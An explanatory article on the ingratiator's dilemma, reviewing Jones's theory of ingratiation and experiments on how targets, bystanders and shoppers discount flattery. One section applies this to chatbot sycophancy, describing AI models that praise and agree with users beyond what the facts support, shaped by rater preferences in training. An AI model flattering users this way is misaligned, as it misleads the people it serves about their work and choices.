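# The ingratiator's dilemma: do people discount flattery from humans and from AI?

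## What the ingratiator's dilemma is

The ingratiator's dilemma, an idea from social psychology, is that the more someone depends on another person's favour, the more reason they have to flatter that person and the more readily others will suspect them of it. This makes flattery hardest to use successfully for the people who need it most. An employee who hopes for promotion has more to gain by praising the manager than a colleague from another department, but that also makes the employee's praise easier to doubt. The idea comes from the American psychologist Edward E. Jones, whose book *Ingratiation* (1964) led to most of the later research on the subject.

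If Jones was right, flattery may be self-limiting, because people would grow more suspicious as the incentive to flatter them grew, and their suspicion would cancel the flatterer's gains. The same question now arises about whether people discount flattery from chatbots, which often praise their users and agree with them more than the facts justify.

### Jones's theory of ingratiation

Tulips (1977), in *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*, quotes Jones's definition of ingratiation as behaviour "designed to increase the attractiveness of the actor to the target". Attractiveness here means being liked or valued, and the target is the person whose liking the actor wants. A bystander is anyone else who sees the attempt.

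Jones sorted the tactics into three classes: praise of the target, agreement with the target's opinions, and self-presentation, which means displaying qualities the target is likely to value (described in Ding, 2022). Jones counted favours as self-presentation, but the article *Ingratiation as a political tactic* lists them separately. The employee who wants the promotion might use all of these. He tells his manager that her talk to the board was the clearest he has heard, and he sides with her on the new software, though he privately thinks it is a mistake. He takes over a rota she hates drawing up, and he lets her know that he was at his desk until nine.

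Whether any of these acts is ingratiation depends on the motive. Vonk, in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation if the helper hopes to borrow the friend's car and plain helpfulness if not. The manager therefore can't observe ingratiation directly and has to infer the reason for a compliment. The employee may not know the reason either, since Vonk holds that much ingratiation is unconscious. That view is slightly at odds with Jones's definition, in which the word "designed" suggests conscious intent.

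Jones recognised that his definition was too broad, because nearly everybody tries to be liked. Tulips explains how he narrowed it by drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who thought that people in conversation tacitly agree to protect each other's dignity. The ingratiator seems to honour that agreement while seeking a later benefit outside the conversation. Jones named three considerations that decide whether a person will try it. The first is the incentive: how much the person wants the benefit, whether anyone else could supply it, and what harm a displeased target could do. The second is how likely the person thinks it is to succeed. The third is whether flattery seems legitimate in the circumstances, and Jones thought that people can usually persuade themselves that they are not flattering.

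### How dependence undermines praise

Dependence has a fairly exact meaning in this literature, which Ding takes from the sociologist Richard Emerson. One person's dependence on another rises with how much they want something the other controls, and falls with how easily they could get it elsewhere. The employee is heavily dependent if he badly wants the promotion, only this manager can grant it, and no other firm is likely to hire him.

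He has a reason to flatter her because he depends on her. He has no formal power over the decision, so he tries to make her enjoy having him around, which is outside their formal relationship. Once she likes him, she finds it harder to refuse or punish him. Jones therefore saw ingratiation as a way for the weaker party to gain some power.

But the manager also knows that she will make the decision and that he wants it to go his way. She can therefore see that a compliment would serve his purposes, even if she doesn't catch him in a lie or notice anything odd in his manner. Psychologists call praise transparent when its purpose is obvious in this way. In a 1996 meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon found that the effects of ingratiation varied with its perceived transparency.

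In terms of Jones's list, the employee's dependence on his manager raises his incentive to flatter her but lowers his chance of success. An honest employee has the same problem, because his position makes him look like a flatterer even if he did admire the talk. The manager also loses, because she learns least from the praise of the people who see most of her work.

According to Ding, Jones also expected liking to rise with small and moderate amounts of ingratiation, then fall as large amounts aroused suspicion. This claim about quantity is separate from the one about dependence, although the two often appear together. Even a single compliment can fail to increase liking if the flatterer is very dependent on the person being praised, while a colleague with nothing to gain may praise freely for years without arousing suspicion.

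### Why a second motive weakens a compliment

In 1973 Jones and the psychologist Camille Wortman set out the reasoning in terms of attribution, or how people explain one another's behaviour. A compliment is weaker evidence of a good opinion when another motive could explain it equally well. Giving the compliment less weight for that reason is called discounting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the manager puts the chance that her talk was good at 50 per cent. A colleague with nothing to gain praises 80 per cent of good talks and 20 per cent of bad ones, so praise from that colleague ought to raise her estimate to 80 per cent. The employee praises 95 per cent of good talks and 85 per cent of bad ones, so his praise ought to raise it only to about 53 per cent. His compliment gives her almost no information, even if he meant it this time, because he would probably have said the same thing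 about a bad talk.

A selfish motive is only one way the manager could explain the flattery. Fisher (1982), in *Effects of the Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure Upon Attribution of Attractive Qualities*, lists five explanations that Jones and Wortman discussed, each with its own effect on how much the target likes the speaker. Applied to the manager, they are as follows.

| How the manager explains the compliment | Effect on her liking for the employee |
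| --- | --- |
| He is trying to manipulate her | Falls below its earlier level |
| He says such things to everyone | Little change |
| The occasion called for a polite remark | Little change |
| He is being kind rather than truthful | May rise slightly |
| He means it | Rises |

She discounts the compliment under four of these explanations, but only one of the four makes her like him less. People can therefore discount a flatterer's praise without disliking him. For example, praise from someone known for being nice to everybody is uninformative, but people don't like him less for it.

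There is also a serious reason to doubt that targets reason like this at all. In *Poisoned Praise*, Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018) point out that earlier research on power supported two opposite predictions. Powerful people tend to be poor at taking others' perspectives and to overestimate how well their subordinates regard them, which suggests that they would readily accept praise. But they also know that their subordinates depend on them, which suggests that they would distrust it. Kunstman and colleagues measured discounting as how far people credited praise to outside causes, such as the other person's wish to be liked, minus how far they credited it to their own qualities. People in powerful roles discounted praise more. Even so, someone who discounts a compliment gives up a pleasant belief about themselves, and the invented numbers leave out that loss.

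Jones described an exchange in which the flatterer gets his favour, the target gets to feel admired, and neither has much reason to look closer. In the vocabulary of his time, he called this an "autistic conspiracy". Vonk adds that bystanders tend to quickly spot a flatterer who depends on the target, while targets are less suspicious. If that is right, the dilemma may be strongest with bystanders, whose opinion matters least to the flatterer.

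### A later use of the term

Research on business leaders uses the phrase in a slightly different sense. Westphal and Shani's *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), a study of company directors, describes the dilemma this way: people of high status are the most attractive targets of influence but also the hardest to win over through ingratiation. The University of Michigan's account of the study says this is because such people are on the watch for insincere flattery. Fradera (2016), in *How expert schmoozers trick themselves into liking their target*, adds that people at the top have had plenty of practice in detecting it.

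The two senses usually apply to the same situations, since people of high status tend to control what others want, but there are exceptions. A clerk who decides on building permits has little status, but an applicant depends on the clerk completely, so Jones's reasoning predicts suspicion of the applicant's compliments. A famous scientist at a dinner may have heard a thousand compliments and still have no reason to suspect a guest who wants nothing from her. In Jones's version the doubt comes from the relationship between the two people, while in the later version it comes largely from the target's experience. An audience may or may not have practice at spotting flattery, but anyone can notice when one person visibly depends on another.

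### When the flatterer is a chatbot

AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user beyond what the facts support. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, offer a similar definition and distinguish cases by whether the model goes along with a factual claim, a judgement or a feeling. An answer can be sycophantic without containing a false statement, as when a chatbot lists the real merits of a business plan and leaves out the flaw that will make it fail.

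To apply Jones's theory to AI, one has to decide who plays the employee's role. Du and colleagues argue that the model, though it produces the words, fits this role poorly because AI systems lack intentions and self-interest, and their agreeableness results from training data, training objectives and design. Others may dispute that AI systems lack intentions, but the dilemma does not depend on this. Suspicion depends on the motive an audience can see, and a chatbot gives no sign of wanting anything from the person it is talking to.

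The training process is a second candidate. Many models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters prefer. If raters like agreement, the adjustments will make the model agree more, and the "gain" is a higher score. This comes closest to explaining where the behaviour originates, but training happens long before the conversation, and nothing in the conversation reveals it.

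The company that sells the chatbot most closely resembles the employee, because it wants something users control, their continued business. By Emerson's measure, however, it depends heavily on its users as a group but very little on any one of them. A user may know that the company wants subscribers and never connect that with the chatbot's kind remark about his poem. Within the conversation, he is the one who visibly needs help, and the chatbot doesn't appear to be asking him for anything. Ding cites research suggesting that flattery arouses less suspicion when it comes from the more powerful party, although a chatbot is not the user's boss.

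By Jones's reasoning, this should make users discount the praise less. There is a commercial motive, but it is less directly connected to the words than the motive in the manager's case. Users may still give the praise little weight, without suspecting anyone of an ulterior motive, if they decide that the chatbot says such things to everyone, which is one of the harmless explanations Jones and Wortman list. The theory does not determine which reaction will prevail.

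People also usually talk to a chatbot alone, Du and colleagues note, whereas human flattery often has witnesses who can ridicule it. In an office, colleagues might roll their eyes at the employee and warn the manager about him. No one can warn a chatbot user this way unless he shows them the conversation.

### What a limit on flattery would require

Any case of flattery, whether from a human or an AI, raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the audience noticed the flattery, whether it thought less of the flatterer, and whether the flattery influenced the audience anyway. The second question is about evaluation, the audience's opinion of the flatterer. The third is about the audience's own beliefs, self-image and choices.

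Flattery can work even when people see through it. Being noticed deters a flatterer only if he loses enough by it to make the flattery not worth the trouble. The manager may notice what the employee is doing and not mind, because she takes it as a sign that he values her good opinion. Or she may mind, and complain about him to her husband, but still walk into the next board meeting more confident about her talks. She may even promote him, and then he has what he wanted even though she thinks less of him.

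The loss must also reach whoever controls the flattery. The employee can see that the manager reacts coldly and change his approach the same afternoon. A company can't watch its users react, so if they privately discount everything its chatbot tells them about their poems but keep using it and rating its answers highly, neither the company nor the training process receives any signal to stop the flattery.

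A skilled flatterer gets the same benefit with less suspicion, for instance by hiding praise inside a request for advice. If the limit depends on the audience detecting the flattery, a skilled flatterer can escape it. But the manager can instead discount all praise from anyone up for promotion, however natural it sounds. Skillful delivery does not defeat this policy, because she doesn't need to detect flattery to apply it. She does need to remember who stands to gain, and to discount even the compliments she wants to believe.

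## How people judge a flatterer as target and as bystander

If people discount praise from anyone with something to gain, they should like a speaker less when he wants a favour, even if his compliment is the same. Psychologists began to test this in the early 1960s by keeping the speaker's words the same and changing only what people knew about his motive.

### Praise from someone who wants a favour

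Hilda Dickoff ran one of the first of these experiments for her doctoral dissertation at Duke University (1961). The participants were all women. Each answered an interviewer's questions while another woman watched, and then learned what the watcher thought of her. The watcher's opinion was very favourable, neutral, or close to the participant's own view of herself. Dickoff told some participants that the watcher was trying to be as accurate as possible, and others that the watcher was a graduate student who hoped they would volunteer for her research. Participants who believed the watcher was trying to be accurate liked her more the more favourable she was. Those told she wanted volunteers liked the flattering watcher less than the first group did, and no more than a watcher who agreed with their own view of themselves.

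Edward Jones, R. G. Jones and Kenneth Gergen (1963) studied how bystanders react to agreement rather than praise. Their participants listened to two students exchanging opinions, one of whom either agreed closely with the other throughout or agreed only some of the time. When this student agreed constantly, listeners who believed he had a reason to want the other to like him thought less of him than listeners who saw no such reason. Fisher cites the experiment in advising that an ingratiator sometimes does better to avoid servile agreement.

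Only targets judged the flatterer in Dickoff's study, and only bystanders did in the 1963 experiment. Jones, Stires, Shaver and Harris compared targets with bystanders in 1968. Some of their participants dealt with an agreeable person who either did or did not depend on them, while others watched. The targets liked him more than the bystanders did, and the bystanders judged him more harshly for being dependent.

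Drachman, deCarufel and Insko (1978) reported a result that seems to contradict Dickoff's. Men in North Carolina heard only praise, only criticism, or a mixture of both about themselves from someone who needed a favour from them. The men knew that the speaker would benefit if they liked him, but those who heard only praise still liked him best. They liked him as much when the praise was inaccurate as when it was accurate.

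The two results are compatible because the experimenters made different comparisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target rates a speaker 5 out of 10 if he gives no compliment, 8 if he gives one and wants nothing, and 6.5 if he gives one and wants a favour. Dickoff measured the drop from 8 to 6.5, which is the discount. Drachman and colleagues measured something closer to the rise from 5 to 6.5, although their alternatives to pure praise all contained criticism, which may have exaggerated the rise. An employee who already wants a promotion can choose only whether to praise his manager, so the rise is what matters for his decision. A flatterer can therefore be better off than if he had kept quiet, even when people discount his praise quite heavily.

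John Seiter (2007) found much the same with money at stake. Two waitresses in northern Utah complimented some of their customers on their choice of dish. Among 94 parties of two, those who heard a compliment tipped 18.94 per cent on average and the others 16.41 per cent. Diners know that waitresses want tips, so the motive was easy to see, but Seiter's figures can't show whether diners considered this motive and tipped more anyway or never considered it.

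People's recollections fit Jones's theory better. When 272 students at a German university each described a time when someone had tried to ingratiate themselves, they rated the attempt as more successful if that person did not depend on them or if they thought the person was just being friendly. However, the question was more likely to elicit flattery that the students had noticed, because a student who took a compliment at face value would probably not have remembered it as an attempt at ingratiation.

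### Pooling the studies

Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies to estimate average effects, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly stronger one on how much others liked the ingratiator. A manager may therefore like an employee more for flattering him but rate the employee's work hardly any higher.

Both effects depended on the circumstances. Ingratiation helped the flatterer more with targets than with observers. It helped less when people could easily see its purpose or when the flatterer aimed it at someone of higher rank, as Jones's theory would predict. Laboratory studies produced much larger effects than studies in real workplaces, but the setting stopped mattering once Gordon took transparency into account. Colleagues may see through flattery more easily because they know how a person normally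 behaves, while strangers in a laboratory have nothing to compare him with.

Gordon also pointed out that a target who sees through flattery may politely act friendly in return while privately thinking less of the flatterer. The flatterer will then think the flattery worked and keep doing it.

*Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017) provides more recent figures, pooled from 18 articles with a combined sample of 8,635. Impression management is broader than ingratiation, since it includes boasting about one's own abilities, but the paper also reports separate results for tactics directed at the other person, mostly compliments, agreement and favours. The effects are given as correlations, where 0 means the tactics and the ratings are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

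In job interviews, the correlation between applicants' tactics and their ratings was 0.27 across all tactics when the rater was also the target, and 0.11 when the rater was an observer, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For tactics directed at the other person, the correlation was 0.21 for targets and 0.09 for observers. The 0.09 comes from only four samples totaling 396 people, but its margin of error (0.04 to 0.13) excludes zero. On average, these observers gave applicants a little credit for flattery rather than marking them down. They may have been lenient because everyone expects applicants to try to please in an interview.

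Flattery doesn't seem to wear off as people get to know each other. Peck and Levashina found that tactics directed at the other person, which include flattery, had a correlation of 0.17 with interview ratings and 0.25 with job performance ratings. For self-promotion, the correlation fell from 0.24 in interviews to a statistically insignificant 0.18 at work. They had predicted this drop because a supervisor already knows how competent an employee is and won't believe inflated claims. The supervisor has no similar record for checking whether the employee's compliments are sincere. However, some of the correlation between flattery and job ratings may arise because employees whose supervisors rate them highly have more reason to be nice to them.

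### Why bystanders dislike people who flatter upwards

Bystanders can be far harsher than the interview figures suggest, especially when they also see how the flatterer treats people who can do nothing for him. Roos Vonk's *The slime effect* (1998) reports five experiments on how people judge someone who is pleasant to superiors. In the first two, participants judged a person who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates extremely dislikeable and "slimy". In the third, which separated the two behaviours, pleasantness towards superiors was enough to make participants suspect an ulterior motive, and unpleasantness towards subordinates then confirmed their suspicion.

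This gives bystanders an advantage even if they are no shrewder than the target. The employee's colleagues can compare how he treats the manager with how he treats the interns. The manager mostly sees how he treats her, so she lacks the comparison that would show whether he is flattering her.

Bystanders make mistakes too. In Vonk's fourth experiment, participants wrongly perceived a person as more likeable towards superiors than towards others, apparently because they had the stereotype of the slimy careerist in mind. In the fifth, they noticed the pattern of flattering upwards and kicking downwards without prompting, however long they had to think. People who see the pattern this easily will sometimes see it in an honest employee who gets on well with his boss.

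Envy may make bystanders judge a flatterer even more harshly. In *Observing flattery* (2013), Chan and Sengupta argue that seeing someone else complimented prompts an unpleasant comparison with oneself, which leads to a negative gut reaction even when the flattery seems sincere.

### Why targets accept the same praise

Vonk's second set of experiments, published in 2002, studied the targets of flattery. ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, a brief for workplace safety managers, describes a series of her experiments in which college students generally liked the people who complimented them, whether or not they thought the compliments were true. Self-esteem, mood and attention are three explanations for why targets and bystanders judge flatterers differently, and each has different implications for whether a target could learn to resist.

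The self-esteem explanation is that targets believe flattery because they want it to be true. Fisher attributes a version of this to Jones, who thought bystanders were more objective because they have no stake in believing compliments addressed to someone else. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) cites Vonk's article, *Self-serving interpretations of flattery*, for the claim that targets think well of flatterers because they want to believe the good things they hear about themselves. If so, a compliment should seem most credible to people who already think well of themselves, since it matches what they expected to hear.

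The mood explanation is that people like a flatterer more because a compliment is pleasant to hear, even when they don't believe it. Vonk told Reuters Health that flattery feels good even to people who know it may not be entirely accurate, and she named mood, self-esteem and the wish to like the admirer as probable factors. A later experiment, *Sincere praise and flattery*, supports this explanation. Participants received sincere praise, flattery or a control response from a face on a screen, and they could tell when they were being flattered. Flattery made them less happy than sincere praise but happier than the control response, and it made them like the face more. However, they also rated the flattery as more reliable than the control response, so they may have partly believed it. Participants who generally sought more praise showed a smaller difference in how much they liked the sincere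 face and the flattering one.

Targets may also be more susceptible to flattery than bystanders because they have less attention to spare. A target has to think of a reply, and may have to return the compliment, while a bystander can simply watch. Peck and Levashina tested this idea against its opposite, that taking an active part in a conversation makes people more alert and so better at filtering out flattery. Their interview results favoured the first idea, since the tactics had more effect on the interviewers, who had to ask questions and judge the answers at the same time. But the applicants were also flattering those interviewers, so self-esteem and mood could explain the results equally well. Limited attention also can't explain why people in the experiment with the on-screen face enjoyed flattery that they had recognised.

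Mood therefore has the best direct support, and self-esteem probably also contributes by making some compliments easy to believe. If praise works mainly because it feels good, thinking over the employee's words that evening may only help the manager see that she has been enjoying flattery. The delay could protect her if the main problem were distraction.

### Targets who have power

The main evidence against this view that targets are easily pleased comes from Kunstman and colleagues. In their first experiment, 121 undergraduates each believed they were working with a partner, who did not exist. Some played the boss, who would evaluate the partner and control the raffle money and extra course credits. Others played the subordinate or an equal. All wrote about how their personality resembled a cheetah, an elephant or a monkey, and the supposed partner then praised them for it.

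The bosses discounted the praise most. They also rated the partner as having more negative traits, such as being fake, than the subordinates did, although the overall effect of role on these ratings was not quite statistically significant. Positive ratings did not differ between the roles.

These targets reacted as Jones had predicted, after only a few minutes of holding power over another student. In a second experiment, Kunstman and colleagues had some partners give praise and others give neutral feedback. High-power participants discounted feedback more than the others did, and among them, discounting went with a lower opinion of the partner only when the feedback was praise. The researchers note that powerful people tend to dismiss other people's opinions in general, so suspicion of flattery may not explain all of their discounting.

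Their first experiment also had no condition without praise, so it measured the same kind of drop as Dickoff's and can't show whether a subordinate would have done better by saying nothing.

### What bystanders think of a leader who rewards flattery

A target who enjoys flattery might still resist it if giving in made her look bad. Rogers and colleagues tested whether giving in makes a target look bad in seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in total. They first asked 105 professionals in Singapore what they had seen at work, and 72 had watched a colleague flatter their leader. Of those, 39 per cent had seen the leader grant the flatterer a favour, often a pay rise or help towards a promotion, and 39 per cent thought the leader did not realise what the compliments were for.

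In the first main study, 181 academics, most of them recruited through a conference, read about a doctoral student who flattered a senior professor and then asked for comments on a research statement and a good word with the hiring committee. The professor agreed in one version and refused in the other. In the second study, 164 people prepared a short video presentation in competition for a $10 bonus. Each saw messages in which a fictitious rival told the experimenter "You must be really smart!" and asked for tips on reaching the next round. The experimenter either gave the tips or declined.

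| What observers rated | Professor agreed | Professor refused | Experimenter gave tips | Experimenter declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naivety (1 to 7) | 2.44 | 1.91 | 2.69 | 1.89 |
| Warmth (change from −3 to +3 for the professor, 1 to 7 for the experimenter) | +1.02 | −0.49 | 5.11 | 4.58 |
| Fairness of academia or of the laboratory (1 to 7) | 3.17 | 3.89 | 4.10 | 5.17 |
| Willingness to take part in another study with the experimenter (1 to 7) | not asked | not asked | 4.98 | 5.83 |

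Observers thought the people who granted the favour were more naive and the institution around them was less fair. The academics also thought the professor was less competent for agreeing, but the laboratory participants did not think the experimenter was less competent. Even the leaders who granted the favour scored well below the middle of the naivety scale. Rogers and colleagues explain that people generally rate leaders as low in naivety, so small differences at the bottom of the scale are still meaningful.

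All the observers in these two studies had seen flattery, and the leaders differed only in what they did next. Some of the disapproval may therefore be for the favour itself, since helping only one competitor is unfair even without flattery. The fourth study addressed this by varying whether the favour followed flattery or had some other reason.

Observers also thought the people who granted the favour were warmer, much warmer in the professor's case. Among leaders, only those the observers did not know gained this advantage. Established leaders lost standing for rewarding flattery and seemed no warmer, perhaps because their staff think first of the colleagues who missed out. Ordinary employees who did a favour for a flatterer also seemed more naive, but not less competent.

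The manager therefore has a reason to resist, especially since her staff know her well. But the penalty is for visibly rewarding the employee, so she can avoid it by refusing him the promotion while still believing everything he said about her talk. This makes the penalty better at keeping flattery from influencing her decisions than at keeping it from inflating her opinion of herself. The penalty also deters her only if she knows about it, and staff who think she has fallen for flattery have good reasons not to tell her, while the flatterer thanks her right away.

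### When nobody else is in the room

Even this protection weakens in private. Jones and Wortman, as described by Fisher, recommended complimenting a target alone, to keep the target comfortable, and making the compliment specific and discerning. The studies of bystanders add other reasons for the flatterer to prefer privacy. No colleague can compare the compliment with how he treats the interns, envy the target, or warn her later. If she grants a favour, such as a promotion, others may see it without knowing about the compliment, and so have less reason to think her naive.

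Targets can also become suspicious without an audience, as Dickoff's participants and Kunstman's bosses did. But both groups could see an obvious motive for flattery, since Dickoff's participants faced a request for volunteers and Kunstman's bosses controlled money and credits. Someone who talks to a chatbot alone has neither a bystander nor as obvious a motive to put them on guard.

If the target acts on private praise, other people can end up judging whether it was deserved. For example, a manager whose employee privately called her talk superb may give it again to investors, who have no reason to flatter her, though the employee may already have been promoted by then.

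## The store leaflet experiment: flattery that is discounted and still works

Someone reading an advertisement alone has no bystander to warn them, but they know the advertiser wants their money. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta used this situation to study how praise affects people after they discount it. Participants read a leaflet in which a fictional department store complimented their fashion sense.

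The store had never seen these readers, so its praise contained no information about how they dressed. In the terms of the invented manager example, it praised 100 per cent of both the people with good taste and the people with bad taste. A reader who put her own chance of having good taste at 50 per cent should not have changed that estimate after reading the leaflet. If it still affected her, it wasn't because she had learned something about herself.

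### Two attitudes towards one store

Chan and Sengupta started from a theory that a person can hold two attitudes towards the same thing at once. An explicit attitude is an opinion the person reaches by thinking and can deliberately revise. An implicit attitude is an automatic favourable or unfavourable reaction.

The leaflet's compliment pleases the reader and makes her like the store more. A moment later she remembers that the store wants to sell her clothes, so she lowers her opinion of it. In the introduction to their paper, quoted by Alex (2010) in *Does Insincere Flattery Work?*, Chan and Sengupta predicted that her first reaction would survive alongside this correction. The first reaction could then guide her whenever she was too hurried to make the correction again or no longer had it in mind.

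To separate the two attitudes, the researchers gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question and let others take as long as they liked. The hurried participants rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably, according to HKUST (2010), an account from the researchers' university in Hong Kong. Even so, participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery meant to sell clothes, Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports. The quick ratings also predicted better than the considered ones whether people said they would shop at the store or join its club.

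HKUST's *The Business of Emotion* describes one of these studies, which had a small sample. The researchers collected quick and considered answers from 55 students, then asked them again three days later about the store and what they intended to buy.

Another experiment gave participants a real choice between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54 per cent took the flattering store's coupon. Of those who came back three days later to choose, 80 per cent did. If the two stores were otherwise equally attractive, about half the participants would have taken each coupon without any flattery, so the flattery seems to have had almost no effect at first. The flattering store gained once participants had had time to stop thinking about its motive.

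In a third study, participants read bad news about the store, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes. Their considered ratings fell, but HKUST reports that their quick ratings did not.

### Who was easiest to flatter

Chan and Sengupta suspected that the leaflet worked because people want to feel good about themselves. Before handing it out, they asked some participants to write about a trait they valued in themselves and others to write about a trait they would like to change. According to Scientific American, the first exercise, known as self-affirmation, weakened the effect of flattery on the quick ratings, and the second, self-criticism, strengthened it. HKUST reports that the self-affirmed participants rated the store lower than people who had not done the exercise, and concludes that flattery did not affect them at all, but the lower ratings show only that the effect shrank.

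Participants who had just described one of their good qualities were harder to flatter. They should have been easier to flatter if flattery worked mainly by matching people's high opinion of themselves. The result favours the mood explanation of why targets accept praise, since people may need a compliment less if they already feel good. The employee's praise might therefore work best after his manager has had a bad week.

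### When shoppers think of the seller's motive

The leaflet's readers could correct their first reaction because the store's motive was obvious. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright had proposed a general account of such corrections in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). In their account, people learn what sellers want, which tactics sellers use and how to cope with those tactics, then use this persuasion knowledge to adjust their opinions of both the product and the seller.

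Most research has found that persuasion knowledge makes people judge a seller's actions less favourably, but *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, notes that the findings vary considerably. Four studies in *Beyond Skepticism* found that persuasion knowledge could make a seller more credible. This may be because someone who knows the usual tricks can also notice when a seller isn't using them.

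Shoppers must also think of what they know about persuasion at the right moment. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, argued that this depends on how easily a motive comes to mind and how much attention the shopper has to spare. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, they varied the first by having a salesperson flatter the shopper either before a purchase, when the motive is obvious, or after it. When the flattery came before, both its busy targets and unoccupied observers used their persuasion knowledge and thought the salesperson less sincere. When it came after, the busy targets were more trusting than the observers. Reminding busy targets of persuasive motives, even in a context unrelated to the sale, made them more suspicious.

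Inattention therefore explains why targets are more trusting than bystanders, but only when the motive is not obvious. Like Campbell and Kirmani's most trusting participants, many chatbot users are busy with a task and see no obvious motive.

### Suspicion after the sale

Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke (2007) found that customers distrusted a flattering clerk even after they had paid, when compliments could no longer help make the sale. Campbell and Kirmani's work would lead one to expect trust in that situation. The researchers set up a sunglasses kiosk in the student union at the University of British Columbia, where 102 students bought a pair. Some customers heard compliments before they paid, some heard them afterwards, and a third group got only ordinary conversation. According to the reporter Lorraine Chan's *Christmas Clerks Beware* (2006), the compliments included "They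 really suit you." All the customers then rated how trustworthy the clerk was.

The researchers called this the "sinister attribution error", meaning that people suspect a bad motive where the situation gives them no reason to. *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004), the doctoral thesis behind the article, also compares the kiosk with an imagined purchase. Real shoppers were even less likely than people imagining the scene to distinguish praise before the sale from praise after it. In another field experiment, the clerk said something negative before the compliment, which might have made the praise sound more honest, but customers responded only slightly more positively.

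Some of this suspicion was probably reasonable. A clerk may compliment a customer who has already paid because he hopes she will come back or won't return the sunglasses. Participants in a later study seem to have suspected such motives. Main, Guo and White (2019), in *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings*, asked 161 undergraduates to imagine buying sunglasses and hearing the compliments before or after paying. When the compliments came afterwards, participants still rated the likelihood that the clerk had been trying to sell something at 4.13 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.59 when they came before.

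Main and colleagues also found that people who had worked in sales reacted differently from people who had not. They reminded some former clerks of their sales work by asking them to list five things they had done in the job, and reminded others of being customers by asking what they did when shopping. The table shows how willing each group was to deal with the imagined clerk again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

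| Participants | Praise after paying | Praise before paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had worked in sales, no reminder | 4.37 | 3.51 |
| Had worked in sales, reminded of that work | 4.12 | 3.14 |
| Had worked in sales, reminded of being a customer | 3.43 | 3.56 |
| Had never worked in sales | 3.53 | 3.57 |

Former clerks were more forgiving when the praise came after the sale, unless they had just been thinking of themselves as customers. People without sales experience were as wary after the sale as before it. Main and colleagues attribute the difference to former clerks' ability to see the clerk's side. They tried to prompt the same perspective in a further experiment with 756 people online, some of whom imagined a sign in the shop asking them to think about an employee's day. Participants without sales experience who imagined the sign distinguished between praise before and after the sale,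 but the overall test of whether the sign affected them differently from former clerks was not statistically significant.

The ordinary shoppers behaved as if they were following the rule suggested earlier for the manager, to discount all praise from anyone who might gain by it. Shoppers who do this will also dismiss some sincere compliments. And if Chan and Sengupta are right, the rule protects only a shopper's considered opinion. She can distrust the clerk and still feel drawn to the shop a few days later. An experiment with warning labels on a chatbot found a similar gap between what people thought of the flatterer and how much it influenced them.

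The kiosk study can't show whether this happened to its own participants, because the researchers measured trust, and did so only after everyone had bought sunglasses. *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, a summary from the American Marketing Association, which published the leaflet paper, nevertheless advises salespeople to use compliments in face-to-face conversations. The kiosk results suggest that doing so could reduce the customer's trust in them while the customer is deciding.

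### How much the leaflet results can bear

Chan and Sengupta's hurried participants had five seconds to give an opinion, which is a long time for an automatic reaction. The Implicit Association Test, a widely used measure of implicit attitudes, times how fast people sort words or pictures into categories, usually about a second or less, without measuring their stated opinions. The hurried participants' answers may show what people think before they have finished correcting themselves, which does not require a second attitude that is unconscious or stored separately. The bad-news result has the same weakness, because people answering in a hurry may not have had time to take the high prices into account.

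Later work by the same researchers, on overheard flattery, counts against the simpler objection that people just give kinder ratings when they are rushed. In *Flattery will get you everything*, Chan and Sengupta (2017) asked 209 female students to imagine hearing a sales assistant compliment another shopper. This time, hurried ratings of the assistant were negative and unhurried ones were positive. Envy also made the students more inclined to buy something, even though they disliked the assistant at first.

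The coupon experiment is better evidence that the first reaction lasts, since it didn't rely on hurried answers. But a single attitude could also explain the result. After three days, participants may have forgotten why they had lowered their opinion of the store while remembering that they had liked something about it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive as people forget their reason for doubting it. The two explanations have the same practical result for the store, because customers often shop days after seeing an advertisement.

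Distrust can also last. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007) describes experiments by Darke and Robin Ritchie in which a deceptive advertisement made people distrust further advertisements 24 hours later, including those from other companies. Flattery may differ because a compliment on someone's taste is hard to disprove, while a false claim about a product can be exposed. Flattery that people can check may therefore be more likely to lose its effect over time.

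The overheard-flattery experiment used the same timed method, but it came from the same researchers and tested bystanders, so it was not an independent replication of the leaflet result. Another team, Cavazza and Guidetti, tested the more basic claim that flattery can work on a whole group at once. In *Captatio Benevolentiae*, they asked 63 Italian students to read a speech by a fictitious candidate for student representative. Readers rated the candidate more favourably when the speech included one sentence praising the students of their own department. Suspicion was low and the praise did not raise it, so the experiment shows that mass flattery can work when people aren't suspicious, but doesn't test whether it still works when they are.

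The leaflet result is harder to apply to two people who know each other. The manager sees the employee every day, and each meeting may remind her that he wants the promotion, whereas the coupon group had three days away from the leaflet. But he can compliment her many times, and if a little goodwill remains each time she discounts a compliment, it could add up. Peck and Levashina's results for job ratings are consistent with this, but they can't show whether the supervisors recognized the compliments as flattery or believed them.

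## Flattery in company boardrooms and what skill changes

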